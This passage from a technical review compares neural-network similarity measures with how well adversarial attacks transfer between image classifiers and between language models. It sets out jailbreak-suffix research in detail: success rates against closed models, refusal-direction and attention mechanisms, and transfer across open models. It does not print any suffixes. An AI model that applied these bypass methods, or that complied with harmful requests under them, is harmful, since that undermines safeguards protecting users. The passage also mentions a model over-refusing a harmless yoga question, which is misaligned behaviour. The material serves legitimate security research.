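To compare activations, a researcher shows the same images to both networks and records one layer of each. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. The researcher then shifts every column so that its mean is zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

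ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

CCA then finds more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the average of the correlations can serve as a similarity score. Because the weights can take any value, CCA ignores any rotation or stretching of the activations. A direction in which the activations barely vary therefore counts as much as the one in which they vary most, which makes the score sensitive to noise. If the layers have more neurons than there are images, CCA can find perfect matches between unrelated networks. A variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which the activations vary least.

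Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its common linear form, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, it checks whether images that have similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. As Wertheizer and colleagues note, this allows the two layers to have different numbers of neurons. CKA ignores rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling. Unlike CCA, it changes when some directions are stretched more than others, and the strongest directions dominate the score.

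Because of this dominance, CKA can be nearly the same for two pairs of networks that a transfer test could easily distinguish. Suppose that network C has two uncorrelated features with equal variance. Network D has the same two features, but the second is only a tenth as strong, and D's next layer multiplies it by ten. C and D then compute the same function, so every attack transfers between them. CCA matches both features perfectly, but the CKA between C and D is only 0.71. Network E has only the first feature. Its CKA with C is also 0.71, but an attack on C that works through the second feature would fail on E.

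CKA can also be high when networks use different parts of the image. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two detectors respond to nearly the same images and CKA is high. An attack that hides only the ears from the first network would not fool the second.

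Jones and colleagues dealt with this problem using image inversion, a technique from Ilyas and colleagues that alters one image to match a network's response to another. For example, suppose one network detects cats' tails and another detects their ears. Altering a toucan to match the first network's response to a cat would produce a toucan with a cat's tail, which the second network would not respond to. Across nine ImageNet architectures, CKA similarity averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs and was much lower on inverted images.

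An inverted image is an attack on a hidden layer with no tight limit on how much the pixels can change, so comparing networks on inverted images is close to testing transfer. However, as in the earlier experiment with such images, the second network may be responding only to the starting photograph of the toucan, which is still visible.

### Comparing transfer with CKA directly

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, studied 20 convolutional networks, which form 380 pairs of source and target. They measured the similarity of each pair by averaging CKA between the networks' layers. They then tested 14 attack variants and used four kinds of correlation to look for a relationship between similarity and transfer rate.

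Klause and Bunzel found no attack for which CKA correlated consistently with transfer. Attacks from AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets showed signs of a correlation, but attacks from the ResNets and RegNets did not. Some coefficients for individual sources exceeded 0.8, but these could reflect very small differences in success rate. For attacks computed on AlexNet, for example, success rates differed by only about 7 percentage points across targets. Klause and Bunzel do not give an overall coefficient.

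The researchers also trained a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests, to estimate the success rate from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. For attacks that use only the source's outputs, 96% of its predictions for targeted attacks and 74% for untargeted ones were within 1 percentage point of the actual rate. But the success rates of both kinds varied little, averaging 94% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Because the numbers of layers could identify individual networks, the tree could also have fitted how fragile each one was. For all untargeted attacks combined, the tree's squared error was 25% larger than that of always predicting the average.

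This is weak evidence against a link between CKA and transfer, because neither quantity varied much. CKA between networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, partly because the average included unrelated layers, such as one network's first and another's last. A second score, which compared only layers at similar depths, ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 but predicted transfer no better.

The success rates are also hard to interpret. Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the network used to compute them, but eight of the 14 variants reached 92% to 94% on other networks. Targeted PGD attacks transferred more often than untargeted ones (75% compared with 46%), the reverse of the usual pattern. The figures may include errors that the attacks did not cause.

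Cox and Bunzel (2025) rely on this work in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. They recommend that companies test a model with attacks from at least one network that has high CKA with it and one that has low CKA, and suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35. They report no new experiments, and the earlier results do not show that these thresholds separate attacks that transfer from attacks that don't. Testing with varied sources is still sensible, since Mamede and colleagues found that attacks from different sources succeed on different images.

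### Similarity between robust networks

Adversarial training seems to make networks more alike. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), Jones and colleagues report that similarity between architectures, measured on inverted images, rises as the networks become more robust. They propose a modified universality hypothesis, under which different architectures learn similar features if training forces them to be robust. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks* (2022) examines shared invariances, the changes to an image that leave both networks' activations nearly the same. It reports that ordinary networks usually share fewer invariances in later layers, but networks trained on adversarial examples share more there.

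Better inverted images could explain part of the first result. An image inverted through a robust network visibly contains parts of the target, such as a fish's fins, so any competent network might respond to it correctly. A comparison on ordinary photographs avoids this problem.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared networks' activations using CKA and three other similarity indices. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar activations by all four indices. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only one of the four rose significantly with robustness, so the effect depends on the data as well as the training.

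On ordinary photographs, however, robust networks agreed on the label less often than ordinary ones did. Three of the four similarity indices were slightly higher for images on which two robust networks disagreed than for images on which they agreed. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced each network's final layer with a newly trained one, agreement rose above that of the original networks, so much of the disagreement came from how the final layers used similar activations. Since an attack succeeds only if it changes the final answer, networks with similar activations could also differ in which attacks succeed against them.

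### Robust networks as sources and targets

Robustness has a large effect on transfer. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) computed targeted attacks on ResNet-50s trained to withstand image changes of different Euclidean lengths. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255. The table shows how often the attacks produced the chosen label on other networks. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

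| Target | Ordinary source | Source trained with changes of length 0.1 | Source trained with changes of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A little robustness in the source network improved transfer to every target. More robustness helped only for the transformers. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use.

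Springer and colleagues then tested whether activations transfer along with labels. They used image inversion on the source, with the same pixel limit, and measured the cosine between the target's responses to the altered image and to the image it was meant to match. With VGG-16 as the target, the average cosine was 0.33 for the ordinary source, 0.53 for the source trained with changes of length 0.1, and 0.33 for the one trained with changes of length 5. With ViT as the target, the figures were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09. They infer that attacks from ordinary networks transfer through a small overlap in features, or through a few very vulnerable features. If so, even a successful targeted attack is poor evidence that two ordinary networks share most of their features.

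The cosines are useful for comparing sources but not targets. CLIP's cosine was 0.53 with the ordinary source, although targeted attacks from that source hardly ever worked on it. CLIP's activations may be similar even for unrelated images.

A higher transfer rate also does not necessarily mean that the slightly robust ResNet-50 is more like ViT. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler sources, whose losses vary less, produce better attacks in general. A slightly robust network may be one of these sources. The test of activations does not settle this, because it relies on attacks from the same networks.

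In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) varied the training of the targets as well. They computed untargeted attacks on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and changed pixels by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. They report the target's accuracy under attack. The table adds its average accuracy before the attack and the share of that accuracy the attack removed.

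| Source and target | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust source, robust target | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Robust source, ordinary target | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary source, ordinary target | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary source, robust target | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise how low accuracy fell when both the source and target networks were robust. This was partly because robust targets were less accurate to begin with. Attacks from robust sources lowered accuracy by just over 50 percentage points for both robust and non-robust targets, though this was a larger share of the robust targets' original accuracy.

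Awad and colleagues attribute the result to shared features. Using a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to the answer, they found that a robust DenseNet relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on the texture of its feathers and on the background. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier finding in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that defended classifiers are sensitive to similar parts of an image. But they show only a few example images and did not measure how similar the networks' activations were. The target networks had also been trained against changes of at most 2 on the same scale, an eighth of the maximum allowed in the attacks, so they may have had little protection against any well-made attack of that larger size.

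More robust models are not always better sources of transferable attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found no consistent relationship between a model's rank and how well attacks made on it transferred. The correlations were between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. This is compatible with the ImageNet results, because if transfer rises with a little robustness and then falls, the correlation across models that are all defended could easily be close to zero.

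### Conditions for a fair comparison

The transfer rate between the same two networks can vary greatly with the attack. Springer and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and VGG-16 as the target. With the same budget, their targeted attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time when they minimised the usual classification loss and 40% of the time when they directly raised the source's score for the chosen label. An attack that fits the source too closely can therefore make two networks look less alike than they are.

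The ranking of network pairs by transfer rate may be more stable than the rates. Hwang and colleagues recalculated SAT for eight of their networks with AutoAttack, and the new scores correlated at 0.98 with the originals. But Mamede and colleagues found that the choice of attack changed whether shared architecture or shared pretraining mattered more, so one attack is not enough to establish a ranking.

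The attack must also work on its source, the network used to compute it. Hwang and colleagues measured SAT for five CIFAR-10 networks, all trained on adversarial examples, and the average score was 3.15, or about 23%. SAT assumes a nearly perfect attack, but many of these attacks probably failed even on their source, so the low score does not show that the networks were dissimilar. Counting only attacks that fooled the source would help, although it would leave out the images on which the source is hardest to fool.

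Experimenters should also compare pairs at several budgets, because a transfer rate near 0% or 100% cannot distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

Averaging the two directions hides differences between them. In Awad and colleagues' results, attacks built on a robust source removed 66% of an ordinary target's accuracy, while attacks built on an ordinary source removed 25% of a robust target's. The average, about 46%, describes neither direction. In Hwang and colleagues' data, a one-directional version of SAT had a correlation of 0.82 with the full score, so the directions differed noticeably even among ordinary networks.

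The target's own robustness is harder to correct for, and a fragile network will seem similar to almost every source. One solution is to measure each target's error rate under a direct attack and under a pattern made without any network, such as Perlin noise. Suppose the noise fools a target on 30% of images and a direct attack fools it on 90%. A transferred attack that succeeds 60% of the time is then halfway between the two. If the noise fooled another target on 55% of images, the same 60% would be much weaker evidence of similarity.

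A test of whether CKA predicts transfer should use networks of similar accuracy that do not share inherited weights, and should use the same images for every pair, limited to those that both networks classify correctly. It should also separate the effect of similarity from the effects of how effective the source is and how fragile the target is. Klause and Bunzel calculated each correlation for one source and many targets, so differences in fragility could hide an effect of similarity. Average success rates in their data ranged from 68% for the least fragile target to 87% for the most fragile. Using one target and many sources would remove those differences but mix the effect of similarity with differences between sources. With many sources and many targets, a statistical model could estimate how effective each source is and how fragile each target is, and then test whether CKA explains any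 of the remaining variation.

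## Jailbreak suffixes that worked on closed language models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known transfer between language models. Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models to find adversarial suffixes, strings that act as jailbreaks when a user adds them to a harmful request. Some of these suffixes also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

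Changes to text can't be made invisible the way small changes to an image can, so a suffix is limited in length (20 tokens, or pieces of words) rather than in how far it alters the input. A model also has essentially two options, to refuse or to comply, so when a suffix makes two models comply, that is weak evidence that they are similar, as with image classifiers that have only two labels.

### Success rates in 2023

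Zou and colleagues used an automatic search to find suffixes that made the source models more likely to begin their reply by agreeing to a harmful request. They ran the search on 25 requests at once. Two suffixes came from two sizes of Vicuna, and a third came from the same two models plus two sizes of Guanaco. Vicuna and Guanaco are both fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA models. The researchers then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests. The table shows the share of requests that each closed model complied with.

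| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| At least one of four attempts works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

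The four attempts in the last row are the three suffixes and a long one made by joining them. If four attempts each had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time, so this row overstates how reliable any single suffix was. The PaLM-2 column also overstates reliability, because the researchers drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any one of them complied.

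Claude 2 hardly ever complied. Zou and colleagues thought a content filter in Anthropic's chat interface might have lowered Claude's compliance rates by blocking some requests before they reached the model. They noted that the API had no such filter.

Parts of one suffix read like a garbled instruction to begin the reply by agreeing. Any model that follows English instructions might respond to that, whatever features it has. But the plain instruction in the second row worked much less often, so instruction-following can explain only part of the effect.

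The suffixes could also fit their source models too closely, as image attacks do. During the search on four models, transfer to closed models improved in the first half and then declined, even though the suffix performed no worse on the source models.

### Vicuna and ChatGPT

Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues point out that this makes Vicuna in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5. They add that attacks on images transfer better between distilled models than between independent ones, as Lukas and colleagues found. The high success rate on GPT-3.5 may therefore be due to this distillation rather than to features that separately trained language models tend to learn.

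The table only partly supports this explanation. GPT-3.5 has the highest rate in the last row, as expected from distillation. But the better Vicuna suffix worked about as often on GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as on GPT-3.5, and nothing indicates that Vicuna learned from PaLM-2. The eight replies per prompt may explain some of PaLM-2's rate, but not the whole rise from 0% without a suffix to 31.7%. Adding Guanaco to the sources raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. With only three suffixes, however, such differences could be due to luck in the search.

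Zou and colleagues suggested a better test: distilling Claude or GPT-4 in the same way and checking whether attacks on the copy work better on the original. They report that suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of target models, but this average doesn't show whether they worked especially well on Claude. A later experiment on open models tested distillation under controlled conditions.

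### Attempts to repeat the result

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran the same kind of search and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. A separate model judged whether each reply was harmful. They then measured how many percentage points a suffix added to the share of harmful replies, averaged over three suffixes for each set of source models. According to Meade and colleagues, the earlier work judged success by checking replies for typical refusal phrases, which can count a useless reply as a success.

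Suffixes from the original sets of source models transferred inconsistently. Some worked on MPT-7B or Guanaco-7B, but on average they did not make jailbreaks more successful on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B or one version of Starling-7B. Those three models had received preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Models whose safety training consisted only of imitating good replies were much easier to jailbreak, both directly and by transfer. As with image classifiers, a high transfer rate may simply mean that the target model is easy to attack.

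Suffixes did not transfer between Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B either, although both models come from the same developer and family. This is only limited evidence against shared weaknesses, because the attacks were also weak on the models they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on Llama2-13B added an average of only 4 points on that model. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% success on new requests for a suffix optimised and tested on Llama2-7B. Results evidently vary a lot with the run, the requests and the way of judging replies.

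In a form of distillation, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B, which had no safety training, on replies from the chat version. Across five benchmarks, the resulting copy gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests, compared with 0% for the chat version. Yet suffixes optimised on the copy soon made it comply. The copy was one of 21 sets of source models that the researchers tried against other models, and none of the 21 produced more than slight transfer to the chat version.

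The copy learned when to refuse but was easier to jailbreak than the teacher, and the teacher did not share its weaknesses. Distillation does not guarantee transfer, even when the two models started from the same pretrained weights. The teacher was a poor target for this test, though, because it resisted suffixes from every source. A teacher that was easier to jailbreak might have shown a difference between suffixes from its copy and suffixes from unrelated models.

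Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer of suffixes to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusion from this, because a company may have patched its model against such suffixes or added filters and hidden instructions. Zou and colleagues had warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. All these figures are for models from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how well suffixes transfer to the closed models of 2025 and 2026.

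### The refusal direction

A success rate shows only that a model complied. With open models, researchers can also examine how a suffix changes the activations. The usual starting point is a direction that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They calculated

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

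using 128 requests of each kind. They did this for every layer and for several positions at the end of the prompt, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects.

Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

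Any model that responds differently to the two kinds of request will have a difference between the two averages, so finding one in all 13 models proves little. Changing a single direction was also enough to switch refusal on or off in each model, which is more informative. But every model has its own coordinates, and Arditi and colleagues did not test whether the directions represent the same thing. They warn that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

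The same approach works on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checks their effects by adding and removing them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. It calculates separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing a dangerous request or one that is beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ, and those for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the rest. Adding any of them has much the same effect on how often a model refuses, which the paper attributes to a core of features that all the kinds share.

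*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further findings from 2025. Wollschläger and others found families of directions that can control refusal. Jiachen Zhao and others separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. If so, a suffix can stop a model from refusing without changing how it recognises harm.

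### Three predictors of success

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the refusal direction can predict which suffixes transfer. The study used four open models, 100 harmful requests and 100 suffixes optimised for each request. Trying each suffix on the 99 other requests gave 990,000 combinations per model. Most of the evidence therefore concerns transfer between requests on one model, which is closer to a universal perturbation than to transfer between models.

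Let a be the model's activation for the request alone, a′ its activation for the request with the suffix, and v the refusal direction. The three predictors are

refusal connectivity = a · v

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (a′ − a) at right angles to v

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and v is a unit vector along the first. If a suffix moves the activation from (8, 2) to (3, 5), the refusal connectivity is 8, the push is 5 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

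Ball and colleagues combined the predictors in a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of successful transfer. The regression also accounted for some requests being easier and some suffixes being stronger than others. The table gives the coefficients after rescaling each predictor to a standard deviation of 1. A positive coefficient means that a higher score goes with more successful transfer.

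| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | From Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The push away from refusal is the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna. When the other two predictors are at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2. The orthogonal shift predicts success in all four models when used alone, but once the regression includes the push, its effect is smaller and differs in sign between models.

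Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for at most 5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 19% to 69% for the three predictors and their interactions. A suffix does not seem to depend much on the subject of the request it was made for.

The only test of transfer between models used Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. For transfer to Qwen, the predictors' coefficients resembled those for Qwen alone. For transfer to Llama 3.2, so few attacks succeeded that no predictor was significant.

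A push away from refusal could be expected to predict compliance, because changing this direction is known to change whether a model refuses. Ball and colleagues therefore also tried altering the predictors, and found small effects in the expected direction. When they changed the search on Llama 3.2 to reward a larger push, the best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, but rewarding the push too heavily lowered it. Rewording requests to align them more closely with the refusal direction made suffixes slightly less successful, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

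These results are stronger evidence of how a suffix succeeds on a given target than of what the target shares with the source. Testing what the two models share would require measuring how far each suffix pushes in both and checking whether the same suffixes rank highly in each. Ball and colleagues did not report this comparison.

### Attention to the suffix

Attention heads may explain how a suffix moves a model's activations away from the refusal direction. These transformer components copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, including the last tokens before the reply. Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests. The suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level seen for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left the alignment high.

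They then examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful request, but the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to itself, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. The random suffix is a useful control, much like Perlin noise for images, because it rules out extra text alone as the cause. The experiment covered only one suffix on one small model.

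*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) extends the finding by comparing suffixes that work on different numbers of requests. Those that work on more requests dominate attention more strongly at the last few tokens before the reply. Encouraging this effect during the search made suffixes work on more requests, and suppressing it in the model made them less effective. "Universal" here refers to requests, so the result does not show that the same suffixes work on more models.

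*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at ICML in 2026, links the effect to attention sinks. These are tokens, such as punctuation and the marker that opens a text, that receive far more attention in transformers than their content seems to warrant. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. Amplifying the sinks' influence raised the success rate by up to 276%, and weakening it cut the rate by up to 84%. The sinks gradually reduced the activations' alignment with refusal across layers.

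The paper found this pattern across several models and methods of making suffixes. It also changed the sinks and observed the result, so its evidence goes beyond correlation. But attention sinks are common in transformers, so this mechanism may come more from shared architecture than from features the models learned separately.

### Suffixes as features

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the argument of Ilyas and colleagues to language models. They propose that a suffix may work because it carries a feature that dominates the reply, and that this feature can be harmless in itself. To test this, they collected harmless requests with harmless replies in a fixed format, either poems or point-by-point answers. Using only these examples, they then searched for suffixes that made a model reply in that format.

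The suffixes usually produced the intended format on new harmless requests. On harmful requests, the point-by-point suffix made Llama 2 comply 67.8% of the time and Mistral 88.3%. The poem suffix made Mistral comply 66.8% of the time but never made Llama 2 comply, even though it made Llama 2 write poems for 88% of harmless requests. So a strong feature can override refusal, but not every strong feature does, and the ones that work differ between the two models.

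Zhao and colleagues also measured whether the request or the suffix dominated the last hidden layer, much as Zhang and colleagues had done with images and perturbations. For this test, the suffixes were made of freely adjustable numbers instead of tokens. On Llama 2, activations for a harmful request plus the poem suffix correlated at 0.95 with those for the request alone and 0.54 with those for the suffix alone. For the point-by-point suffix, the one that defeated refusal, the correlations were 0.47 with the request and 0.78 with the suffix.

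In a second experiment, they derived suffixes from harmful requests and replies, and some of these also imposed a recognisable style. One often made the model answer harmless questions as a BASIC program. This supports the idea that jailbreak suffixes can carry meaningful features. It doesn't show that models share those features, because the researchers derived the format suffixes separately for Llama 2 and Mistral, and their measure of "transferability" is how well a suffix works on new requests to the same model.

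### Similar mechanisms and similar training

Finding the same mechanism in several models is better evidence of similarity than a success rate, because a model with weak safety training may comply after almost any odd suffix. The attention and refusal measurements show how the suffix took effect, and they concern internal features directly, unlike most of the transfer experiments on images.

Similar safety training could still produce much of this pattern. Developers teach chat models to refuse similar kinds of request, often in similar words. Each model needs some internal signal that leads to refusal, and a successful jailbreak has to weaken that signal or its effect on the reply. One model might recognise a harmful request mainly from particular words and another from the user's apparent purpose. The same suffix could suppress refusal in both, even if they used largely different features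 to detect harm.

Quite different attacks can also have similar effects inside a model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction from one type of jailbreak and used it to make a model more resistant to other types that had little similarity in meaning to the first. They also found that effective jailbreaks reduced how harmful the request appeared in the model's activations, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that a jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful. If dissimilar jailbreaks suppress refusal in a single model, seeing refusal suppressed in two models does not show that both process the suffix in the same way.

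To separate the effects of shared features from those of shared training, researchers could compare models whose developers used different refusal data and methods. They would need to check whether a suffix affects the same kinds of feature in each model before it reaches the refusal direction. For the closed models that Zou and colleagues attacked, only the companies could do this. Outsiders could see the replies but not the activations or the full training data, so they could not tell whether GPT-3.5 complied because it had a mechanism like the one in open models, because Vicuna had been trained on its answers, or for some other reason.

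## Jailbreak transfer and similarity among twenty open language models

Researchers can read the activations of open models, so they can measure jailbreak transfer and internal similarity on the same pairs of models. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) did this for 20 open models and concluded that jailbreaks transfer because the models represent text in similar ways. They also used distillation to make some models more alike and checked whether transfer increased.

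### Strength and success

The study used seven Llama models from Meta, seven Gemma models from Google and six Qwen models from Alibaba, all from 2024 and with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. An earlier version of the paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the method in detail. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak methods to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini with fixed instructions, scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (full help with the harmful request).

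If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores of one model's ten answers to a prompt, then

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

If a prompt gets nine refusals and one answer scored 0.8, its strength is 0.08 and its success is 0.8. Collecting only one answer per prompt would often have been misleading, because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1. In a talk on the paper, Angell (2026) said even ten answers are far too few to catch rare harmful ones.

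For each source and target, the researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted whether it worked on the target. They counted a prompt as working if its success on the target was at least 0.5. Their measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Suppose five prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 on the source, and only those with 0.9 and 0.4 work on the target. Comparing each working prompt with each of the three failures gives six comparisons. The working prompt is stronger in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

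Unlike a transfer rate, the AUROC depends only on the order of the prompts, so it is not high just because the target is easy to jailbreak. But if some jailbreak methods work better than others on nearly every model, much of the order will be the same even for models with little in common. Calculating the AUROC separately for each method would remove this effect.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

To compare two models' representations, Angell and colleagues gave both models 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. They recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reply, four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The similarity score is

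m = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

where G₁ contains every pairing of a prompt with one of its neighbours in the first model, and G₂ does the same for the second.

Suppose each list has only three neighbours. For a question about boiling eggs, one model's closest prompts are about rice, pasta and omelettes, and the other's are about rice, pasta and tea. The lists share two of the four distinct prompts, so this question alone would give a score of 0.5. With lists of 100, a score of 0.5 means the models share about 67 neighbours per prompt on average. Random lists would share about one, for a score of 0.005.

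The score depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so it can compare models with different numbers of neurons, and it does not change if one model's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. Angell thinks CKA, the index used in several of the image studies, is a very similar choice and that neither is clearly better. The researchers tried different layers and kept the depth that best predicted transfer, so the relationship they report is probably somewhat stronger than it would be at a depth chosen in advance.

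They used harmless prompts so that the score would not just measure whether two models refuse the same requests. Angell argues that this makes a link with jailbreaks more impressive, since the prompts have nothing to do with safety. A listener at the talk objected that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such cases could exist. The 20 models include no such pair, because all had received safety training.

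### The platonic representation hypothesis

The neighbour measure comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they learn from different data, with different objectives, or from images instead of text. The hypothesis is related to universality but concerns how a model arranges inputs relative to one another. Two models could arrange inputs similarly without having matching neurons or circuits.

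When Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models, alignment rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the alignment was poor or was strong but obscured by noise. Their score is not directly comparable with Angell and colleagues'. Huh and colleagues divided the number of shared neighbours by the length of the list, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains, so the question about eggs would score 0.67 instead of 0.5. They also used only ten neighbours.

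Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the link between a language model's performance and its alignment with vision models weakens when the comparison includes more samples. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity appears only with the neighbour measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models do converge on the same neighbours, but the convergence weakens as the measure requires closer agreement on distances.

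A jailbreak prompt has to move a model's activations far enough, and in the right direction, to stop the model from refusing. In Stevinson and colleagues' theory of superposition, whether an attack transfers depends on the angles between features. The same prompts can be neighbours in two models even if those angles differ, so a high neighbour score is only indirect evidence that the models share the geometry an attack would exploit.

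### Results for the pairs of models

Angell and colleagues report results for 380 pairs of models, counting each pair once in each direction. But the neighbour score is the same in both directions, and they averaged the two AUROCs, so only 190 of the pairs are distinct.

No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity had a high one. In those pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other even though the two models represented harmless prompts quite differently. Angell called the overall correlation loose. If shared representations were the only reason for transfer, the dissimilar pairs should have had lower AUROCs. Weaknesses common to most safety training could explain the high values, as could jailbreak methods that work on almost any model.

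Belonging to the same family could also raise both similarity and transfer between two models without either causing the other. Same-family models were generally more similar than models from different families, and Angell noted that models in a family may share training data or be distilled from one another. They probably also share much of their safety training. A correlation calculated only on the 133 of 190 pairs that combine two families would be more informative.

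The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. This is weak evidence of a trend, because only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 distinct pairs, four of them within a family, and each model appears in five of the pairs.

### Persona prompts and ciphers

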